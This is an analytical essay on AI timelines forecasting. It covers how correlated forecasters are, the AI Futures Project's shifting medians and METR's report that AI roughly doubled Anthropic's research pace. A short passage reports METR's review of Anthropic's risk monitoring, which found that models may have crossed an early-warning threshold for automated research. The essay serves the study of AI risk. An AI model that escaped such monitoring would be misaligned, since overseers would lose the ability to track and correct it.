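In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive "gave basically the same answer, independently". One extrapolated time horizons, another coding uplift, and the third the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues called the match somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast.

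The revenue method is based on revenue having grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company will have when it first gets an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the team expected a slowdown and chose a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year.

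The three methods use different measurements, so if METR has misjudged how long its tasks take people, the revenue figures will be unaffected. But time horizons, uplift and revenue all rise when the same AI models improve, so they were likely to rise together. The methods also share most of the AI Futures Model, including its forecasts of computing power, staff and AI's help with research. They differ in how they estimate the level of ability an Automated Coder needs, but if computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early.

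Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three methods. He says he guessed them without working out the resulting dates in his head, and the team tried not to look at results first. That is better than adjusting the inputs until they produce the expected dates. But he had published a median of mid-2028 only four months earlier, and someone who expects an Automated Coder in about two years will tend to find inputs plausible if they fit that expectation. He also partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast uplift was growing, so not all the inputs were his own.

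Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead used the same model and could choose among the same three methods. Their all-things-considered medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2030 and January 2029, respectively. These dates differ by up to 26 months, whereas changing the method hardly moved Kokotajlo's date. The medians include adjustments made outside the model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the methods agreed largely because one person had supplied their inputs.

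Kokotajlo also mentioned a fourth convergence. If progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He moved his forecast a month earlier because of this. But he had helped write the scenario, so it was hardly an outside check on his views.

Experiments on other kinds of estimates suggest that Kokotajlo's slight gain in confidence was reasonable, although "independently" was too strong a word. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) asked people to estimate correlations in several ways and found that averaging one person's answers across methods could improve them. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared this with averaging different people's answers and found that adding people generally helped much more than adding methods.

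### One report and many new forecasts

Three months later, a single publication changed many forecasters' views at once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they named the report as the biggest reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, assuming the report was right. Christiano made new predictions of very rapid progress.

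Outsiders couldn't check the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters who relied on the report were therefore deferring to METR's reading of evidence they hadn't seen. If METR misread it, these forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

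The group of sources had hardly grown since Clarke's survey. The five people its respondents named most often, not counting the respondents themselves, included Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano. Cotra now works at METR, and she concluded from her colleagues' report that AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Christiano changed their forecasts after the report.

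*Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how to combine opinions that depend on each other because people share information. The main danger is counting the shared information more than once. Suppose two forecasters begin with even odds that AI will automate AI research by 2028. Both read the same report and give it a likelihood ratio of 4. Each also has separate private evidence with a ratio of 2, so each arrives at odds of 8 to 1. A reader who multiplies their odds gets 64 to 1. The right answer is 4 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, because the report should count only once. If she has already taken the report into account, the forecasters' private evidence should multiply her odds by only 4. If they have no private evidence, their forecasts shouldn't change her odds, unless their reaction to the report shows her that she had misjudged it.

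In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the report consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. Six weeks earlier, the document accompanying Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that many people were only now making updates they should have made months before. If he is right, the burst of new forecasts in November partly reflects when people started paying attention, and readers who had followed the companies' announcements should have reacted less.

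Checking a different source of data can be more useful than asking one more person about the same report. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them after comparing Anthropic with its rivals. In an OpenAI survey of its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that AI was making these researchers about 1.3 times as fast, whereas an earlier attempt to explain Anthropic's progress had used a factor of seven.

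The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI asked about the gain over an older model rather than over having no AI. But a mistake in METR's reading of Anthropic's data would not affect OpenAI's survey, so the survey can reveal errors that another reaction to METR's report would repeat.

### Who forecasts, and which forecasts spread

Forecasters who form their views independently can still seem to agree more than they do if readers hear from only some of them. Suppose 200 people know enough to forecast AI, and half of them expect an Automated Coder before 2032. If 40% of that half publish a forecast but only 10% of the others do, readers will see 40 early forecasts and 10 late ones, so 80% of the published forecasts will be early even though the group is evenly divided.

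Such a difference is plausible, because someone who thinks powerful AI is 50 years away has little reason to spend months forecasting it. But people may also have started working on AI because they noticed early how fast it was improving, in which case the forecasters would be unrepresentative but right. Counting published forecasts can't distinguish these explanations, so it helps to also look at panels of people recruited to forecast, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose median dates are much later.

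Striking forecasts also spread more widely than cautious ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested thinking of *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with only about a one-in-five chance of events moving faster. Many readers still took 2027 as the team's central forecast.

People who follow the subject also keep meeting the same few sources. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses METR's time horizons, data from Epoch AI, the AI Futures Model and one of its quarterly updates, among other works. Someone who hears the episode and then reads METR and the AI Futures Project will encounter much of the same evidence twice. The forecasters and METR are also less separate than they may look, because Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author in April 2025, contributed to the METR measurements that Kinniment and colleagues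 published in November 2026. This overlap doesn't cast doubt on the measurements.

Sceptics' views can be left out of the discussion altogether. A commenter on Clarke's post worried that people concerned about AI risk dismissed critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus so readily that his doubts might make them expect AI sooner. The commenter also thought they were ignoring whole fields, including the history of technology and mainstream cognitive science.

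### When agreement does add evidence

Forecasters may agree simply because they are all responding to the same good data. Ten people reading the same thermometer will agree without any groupthink. Their agreement shows that they have probably read it correctly, but not that the thermometer works. Similarly, if ten forecasters independently conclude that the AI time horizons METR measures are growing exponentially, a reader can be fairly sure they haven't misread the chart, but still doesn't know whether a long time horizon means that AI can do an engineer's job.

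The value of agreement also depends on who agrees. Cooke found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well their panel performed. Experts whose ranges hit and missed the truth on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be the most accurate members of accurate panels and the least accurate members of inaccurate ones. Anyone who treats consensus as a sign of accuracy therefore needs another reason to trust the panel.

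When forecasters start from different models and reach similar dates, their agreement provides some independent evidence, because a mistake in one model needn't affect the other. Kwa's model, which has a median of 2032, avoids any errors that come from using time horizons. But Kwa took some inputs from other timelines models, so his model's agreement with them is weaker evidence than it first appears.

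Continued disagreement among forecasters can be a good sign. After the August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for TED-AI hadn't moved closer together, although they had worked on the same model. Lifland found this somewhat concerning, and a member of the team wanted them to discuss it more. Another reader preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views without pressure to conform. Discussion can correct plain mistakes, but it also tends to raise r. The gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested that each was still using his own judgement, so a later convergence would have been more informative if it had come from separate evidence, but in November both changed their forecasts in response to the same report.

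### What a reader can check

The easiest check is to trace each forecast back to its main measurements and count groups of forecasts that share a source, instead of counting people. Suppose eight of ten forecasts rely on data from Anthropic and the other two rely on an unrelated source. If errors within each group correlate at 0.8 and the groups are independent of each other, the eight count as 1.2 independent forecasts and the two as 1.1, for a total of 2.3. If all ten relied on the Anthropic data, they would count as only 1.2.

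Forecasters with different data may still have borrowed each other's inputs. Visitors to the AI Futures Project's website can compare its members' forecasts, and the project sometimes notes in its updates when one member adopted a colleague's estimate. If two models use the same forecast of computing power, their agreement does not support that forecast.

A forecast that someone wrote down before talking to colleagues or reading their forecasts is better independent evidence than a later revision, even if the revision is more accurate. Panels can preserve this evidence by collecting private estimates before any discussion and publishing them alongside the final ones. Clarke suggested that individual forecasters say plainly where a date came from, for example that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into somebody else's model. When forecasters don't say where a date came from,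 a reader should assume that those forecasters share sources with the people they usually read.

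## How have the forecasts fared since April 2025?

The milestones in these forecasts had not clearly been reached by early December 2026, so nobody can score the dates yet. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have revised their medians several times and graded their scenario against events. In November 2026, METR also estimated a quantity that the AI Futures Model (AIFM) predicts, which was the hardest test of the model so far.

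### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The table shows all-things-considered medians that the AI Futures Project has published since *AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave only the size of the shift, about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
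| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

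Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after the corrections to the April 2025 model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 after seeing early results from the AI Futures Model (AIFM), which came out in December 2025. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

Some of this delay would be expected even without evidence of slow progress. If a forecaster thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, she should move her median a month later for every month that passes without it. The nine months to January 2026 would therefore account for nine months of delay. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, so most of the change had other causes.

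In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates. METR's updated task set showed a faster trend than the old one, and new models had kept up the fast growth that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

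By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time mattered more than his lower threshold. The best 80% horizon that spring was about an hour and a half, so three years of work was 12 doublings away and one year 10.4. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, which is Lifland's median estimate if effective compute grows steadily, shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 cuts the time to reach three years from 43 months to 32. Lowering the threshold to one year cuts less than three months more. The total reduction of about 14 months is close to the actual shift in Kokotajlo's median, and most of it comes from the doubling time, the input nearest to a measurement.

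In August, Lifland and colleagues described their forecasts as only slightly shorter, although Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved by more than six months. They also clarified that their dates now apply to a world where AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied some allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the team had already been assuming there would be none, so the older forecasts in the table may not all be based on the same assumption.

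The November change was much larger. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By November 10 Lifland and colleagues all thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, which the AIFM places before an SAR, had been January 2030.

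### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It scored each measurable prediction by the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so something expected after six months scored 0.5 if it took a year. The project then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average, and settled on roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project considered these figures a worse guide.

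In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a clear miss. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Computing power grew mostly on pace, although the project doubted that any company had yet done a training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

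Whether the time horizon forecast held up depended on which predicted line the project used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical April 2025 model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line on the website.

AI's help with software research was well behind the forecast. The project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning. This matters more than a missed valuation, because everything in the scenario from 2027 onwards depends on AI's help with research. An average that includes revenue and data centres can be close to the forecast even when the mechanism that produces superintelligence is behind.

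The scenario reaches full coding automation about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these would take 32 and 51 months (21 and 33 divided by 0.65), which gives the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The project then adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August the project's estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be because the project stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench score, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. The scenario's largest error was now about public awareness of AI, though the team wondered whether it had picked a poor survey to measure this. The scenario had also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in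 mid-2026, and that American AI companies would have stronger security than they did.

Astral Codex Ten had presented *AI 2027* as a fast scenario, so progress falling somewhat behind it doesn't count against the authors' probabilities. The grading is more useful as a check on the order of events, which the scenario predicted fairly well for 2025. It predicted, for example, that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

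### The time horizon beat its long-run trend

METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, turned out to be too slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the updated task set, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success, once it takes up a sizable share of their computing power.

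Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how a forecast based mainly on the old trend soon looked too low. In January 2026 the best 50% horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for the possibility that the recent faster growth would continue, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so more than half of the doublings she had expected for the year had apparently already happened.

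The measurement is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon grew from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, it doubled every 3.6 months. The doubling time would be about six months at the low end of the interval and about two months at the high end. Growth was therefore probably faster than the seven-month trend, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much.

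The April 2025 model can be compared with the actual growth of the 80% horizon, which rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a little over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model about 14 months later. Those 3.6 doublings would have taken 25 months at seven months each, 16 months at Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months each, and 14 months on the forecasters' superexponential curve.

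On this measure, the forecasters' judgement was more accurate than METR's long-run trend. But METR's data for 2024 onwards had shown a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have given 13 months. Extending that recent trend would have been about as accurate as using the full model. Three or four doublings are also too few to show whether growth is exponential or superexponential, the assumption that has the largest effect on the later dates.

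Measurements of the newest models can't settle this either. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Forecasters have had to use other evidence, including data from inside AI companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got access to such data in the second half of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal records. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it gave METR free use of its AI and could redact any non-public information.

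METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

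When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz points out that the choice between public and internal models also matters. Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a steady trend with one jump, at Mythos, but that reading doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included.

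The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence for the cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

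The same investigation raised doubts about Anthropic's own monitoring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### A speed-up that the model made very unlikely

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits the benchmark estimate, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February the project had found AI's help with research well behind the scenario, so its assessment of the scenario's most important mechanism had reversed in nine months.

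The AIFM had implied that this was unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the team's most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The forecast was less than three months old and was about a quantity the model calculates, so neither a long time horizon nor a vague milestone can explain the miss.

Some caution is still necessary, because a forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions should expect about one surprise of this size, and people write about the surprise more often than about the other 24 predictions. The size of the surprise also depends on which of METR's numbers is right. If progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. If the factor was 1.9 and AI caused half of the increase, its contribution would be about 1.45.

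But this output is important, because people use a model like the AIFM instead of a straight line to include the effect of AI on AI research. If METR's central estimate is right, the team was right to include that effect but badly misjudged its size. When the team replaced the April 2025 model, it reduced AI's early contribution, which helped move its forecast dates later. At least part of that reduction may have been unwarranted.

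People who didn't rely on the AIFM were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The model's 33 inputs didn't prevent an error that its authors shared with many of their colleagues, but the miss doesn't show that unaided judgement would have done better.

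### Simpler models beside the AIFM

The team examined both the inputs and the structure for the cause of the miss, but its analysis was preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. It also compared the AIFM with several simpler methods and published the dates each gave for an SAR.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
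| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AIFM, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from AI, so the team considers them conservative in that respect. Davidson's model could instead give too early a date, because it assumes that software improvements alone can make progress accelerate until AI reaches superintelligence. The self-reports could also give too early a date. METR (2026) warned in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its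 questions were framed. The August uplift model used similar surveys.

The last row needs more explanation. The team kept its old ranges for every input, ran the simulation, and threw away the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. If M is the set of matching inputs, the new distribution is

p(x | M) = p(x) / P(M) for x in M, and 0 otherwise

This is Bayes' rule applied to a simulation, and it is a sound way to learn from an observation if the model's structure is right. But under 4% of Kokotajlo's runs, or fewer than 200 out of 5,000, had a speed-up of at least 1.7. These runs had unusual combinations of inputs, such as an AI whose research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. The forecasters chose the input ranges with typical values in mind and had little reason to check whether the extreme combinations made sense.

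Filtering can also make the forecast worse if the model's structure is wrong. If Anthropic sped up partly for a reason the model leaves out, the filter would still keep the runs in which the included factors are strong enough to explain the whole speedup. The team found a sign of this sensitivity when it also required AI's contribution in May 2026 to be 1.2. The forecast dates became later, because most of the runs that matched November alone had AI's contribution growing faster than that.

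### What a doubling implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as fast if overall progress doubled. Progress comes partly from software and partly from computing power, which AI was not making grow faster. If software accounts for a share φ of normal progress and must supply the whole increase, it has to improve k times as fast, where

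(1 − φ) + φk = 2, so k = 1 + 1/φ

If φ is between a half and two thirds, k is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, labour must become k² times as productive, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

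That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, though METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If the process compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but she does not present this as a settled forecast.

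Davidson thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He found the first link much stronger than he had thought, because AI's contribution to labour had apparently risen enormously while benchmark scores had risen only as much as they previously would have in about two years.

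The evidence on the other links is less clear. A doubling without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still keep progress from becoming more than several times faster than it is now, and METR's data don't test that. Davidson also notes that doubts about one link strengthen the case for another, because if AI supplied less of the extra labour than METR thinks, either research effort produced more progress than expected or some other input grew. He concludes that the loop could still turn out either way, and he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

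Tadepalli thinks one of those other inputs, the computing power used for experiments, did grow. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power. A model by Greenblatt implies that doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore expects the extra computing power for experiments to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's labour does.

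This is a plausible omission, but if the effects multiply, correcting for the factor of 1.24 still leaves a factor of about 1.5 out of 1.9 to explain. If Anthropic bought the extra machines because AI had made research more productive, AI is still part of the cause, but a forecaster can't assume that the company can keep buying them at the same rate.

Tadepalli also finds the implied speed of Anthropic's researchers hard to believe. If a research team's output grows with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast raises output as much as having 49 times as many people. A company that gained this much from AI should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. The OpenAI survey, with a similar question, implied a gain of only about 1.3 times over an older model.

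His objection to the date of TED-AI is separate and, for forecasts of superintelligence, more important. The METR report is about the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines accept may happen soon. But they expect AI to need data from other fields that it can't get by doing AI research, and METR measured nothing that bears on this. The AIFM treats the step from an SAR to TED-AI as more of the same kind of progress. The team's 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 relies on that assumption, which the November evidence doesn't test.

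### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what time horizons METR would find, because METR's tasks no longer measure the best models reliably. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the same model's horizon in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too high for both companies. For the best model as of September 1, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, but his ratios imply a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

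A gap this large casts doubt on any forecast that treats METR's horizon as a measure of ordinary work. But the two kinds of horizon differ for reasons that have little to do with AI's progress. METR's staff, who knew the code, did some tasks 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. If the company data are based on how long tasks take people who know their projects, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

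Impossible requests could explain more of it, as critics suggested to Naam. If 15% of real requests are too confused or badly specified for anyone to fulfil, an AI must succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. Under METR's logistic formula, with b equal to 1, the horizon at 94% success is a quarter of the horizon at 80%.

A constant 33-fold gap would push the forecast dates back by about 20 months, assuming a doubling time of four months, but would not end the trend. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because the real-world horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, METR's trend will overstate both how capable AI is at ordinary work and how fast it is improving. However, four months is a short period, and people may give AI harder requests as it gets better.

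Google DeepMind's published results on research automation also suggest less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. Tadepalli considers them closer to OpenAI's results, although Naam notes that Google has only begun to release this kind of data.

Tadepalli also draws a conclusion from Google's recovery. Six months earlier, Google's public models were clearly weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If having the best internal AI gave a company a large and growing lead in research, Google should have fallen further behind, yet its newer models closed much of the gap in public models. Its internal models may still be weaker, and a company with enough computing power can catch up in other ways. Google's recovery is therefore evidence that AI's help isn't decisive for every company, but it doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

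For the forecasts to hold, only one company has to automate its research. But the three companies have broadly similar AI, so anyone who thinks AI caused Anthropic's acceleration has to explain why its rivals report much less. Anthropic may have better internal models or use them better. METR may also have overestimated the effect. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations while the most informative evidence remains redacted.

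### Healthy updating or loose inputs?

Forecasters should update on new information, so a large swing isn't necessarily a mistake. But probability theory limits how often large swings should happen. If a forecaster gives a fixed event a probability of q, the expected value of her future probability must also be q, since otherwise she should change her forecast now. Her chance of ever raising it to p or more is therefore at most q/p.

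Lifland's November revision passes this test. In August he had given the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives it about an 18% chance of arriving before 2028. If an SAR comes after the Automated Coder, he must have given it a lower chance than that. In November he gave an SAR a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028. A well-calibrated forecaster could move from 18% to 50% up to 36% of the time. But the jump implies that he treated three months of news as at least 4.6 times as likely if an SAR arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't, which is a lot to infer from one company's data.

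A change in a median can also exaggerate how much a forecaster's beliefs have changed. When Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2035, his probability that it would arrive by the middle of 2031 might have fallen from 50% to, say, 35%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of less than two would be enough to cause that drop. His probability was spread so thinly over the 2030s that a small change in belief could move the median by years.

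The reasons the dates changed are more informative than the size of the changes. In April 2026, the dates moved because measurements of new AI models changed the estimated doubling time, which is how a useful forecasting model should respond. In 2025, the dates moved later largely because the forecasters found errors and omissions in their own work. These corrections taught them about their forecasting model but hardly anything about AI. If reconsidering diminishing returns can move a date by years, the evidence never tightly constrained that date.

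It is hard to learn from a forecasting record before the milestones arrive, as Lifland's view of the first model shows. In August 2026 he thought his April 2025 forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder was better than his model's earlier date. By November he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. If that happens, the 2025 model will have come closer than his own adjusted forecast, even though it contained a coding error and assumed no diminishing returns. Those two mistakes would have partly offset an underestimate elsewhere, so the model's closer date would be a poor reason to trust it next time.

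Tadepalli suspects that people updated more readily on METR's alarming report than on evidence pointing the other way. A forecaster who moved their SAR date two years earlier because of Anthropic's data should be willing to move it somewhat later because of OpenAI's and Google's. But Todd found that most forecasters had been too slow for the previous 18 months, so a large move towards earlier dates may also correct an accumulated bias.

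Half of the runs kept in the filtered AIFM reach an SAR by February 2027. If Anthropic still depends on its human researchers that spring, the filter will probably have favoured runs that were too fast, even if an SAR arrives later in the year and the team's broader forecast is right.

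## How far should a reader move on seeing such a model?

A reader who already has a view on AI timelines can decide how far a new model should move it in either of two ways. She can treat the model as an argument that may be sound or unsound, and combine its forecast with the one she would make if the argument were unsound. Or she can treat the model's publication as evidence, and ask how much more likely it was to be published if AI of this kind is close than if it is not.

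### Mixing the model with another view

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientific reports that put the probability of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. They argue that this figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

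In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

For a timelines model, P(A) is the weight, w, that the reader gives to the model. Suppose the model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 35%, the reader would otherwise say 5%, and she sets w at 0.3. Her new probability is

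0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 5% = 14%

This correction is large even for a moderate figure like 35%, because a timelines model is more likely to be flawed than not. Ord and colleagues thought the correction mattered mainly for extreme probabilities and might only change a moderate one from 10% to 10.001%, but they had in mind arguments that are almost certainly sound.

The same weight can apply to every date in the forecast. The first two columns of probabilities below are invented for illustration.

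| Milestone arrives by the end of | Model | Reader's other view | Mixed, w = 0.1 | Mixed, w = 0.3 | Mixed, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 5% | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| 2030 | 55% | 10% | 15% | 24% | 33% |
| 2035 | 75% | 22% | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| 2050 | 90% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

If the reader gives the model a weight of 0.3, her probability for 2027 almost triples. Her median moves from 2050 to about 2043, which is still 13 years later than the model's. If she reports only her median, she leaves out the larger change in her view.

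The reader doesn't need a precise value for w, the weight she gives the model. Each extra 0.1 adds only three percentage points to her probability for 2027, so if she can't choose between 0.1 and 0.5, she still knows her answer should be between 8% and 20%. Even if she otherwise thought the milestone impossible, she would have to give the model a weight under 3% to keep her probability below 1%, which requires great confidence that the model is unsound. Such confidence is sometimes reasonable, because a model's output alone is no reason to give it weight.

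### What should the weight depend on?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's laws for the path of an asteroid. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by choosing which planets to include. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C means that the calculations are correct, then

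P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For a timelines forecast, the theory might be that AI's abilities grow with effective compute and that better AI speeds up research. The model would be the particular curves and inputs, and the calculations would be the code. A reader who gives the theory, model and calculations probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.85 of being right can multiply them to get a weight of about 0.3.

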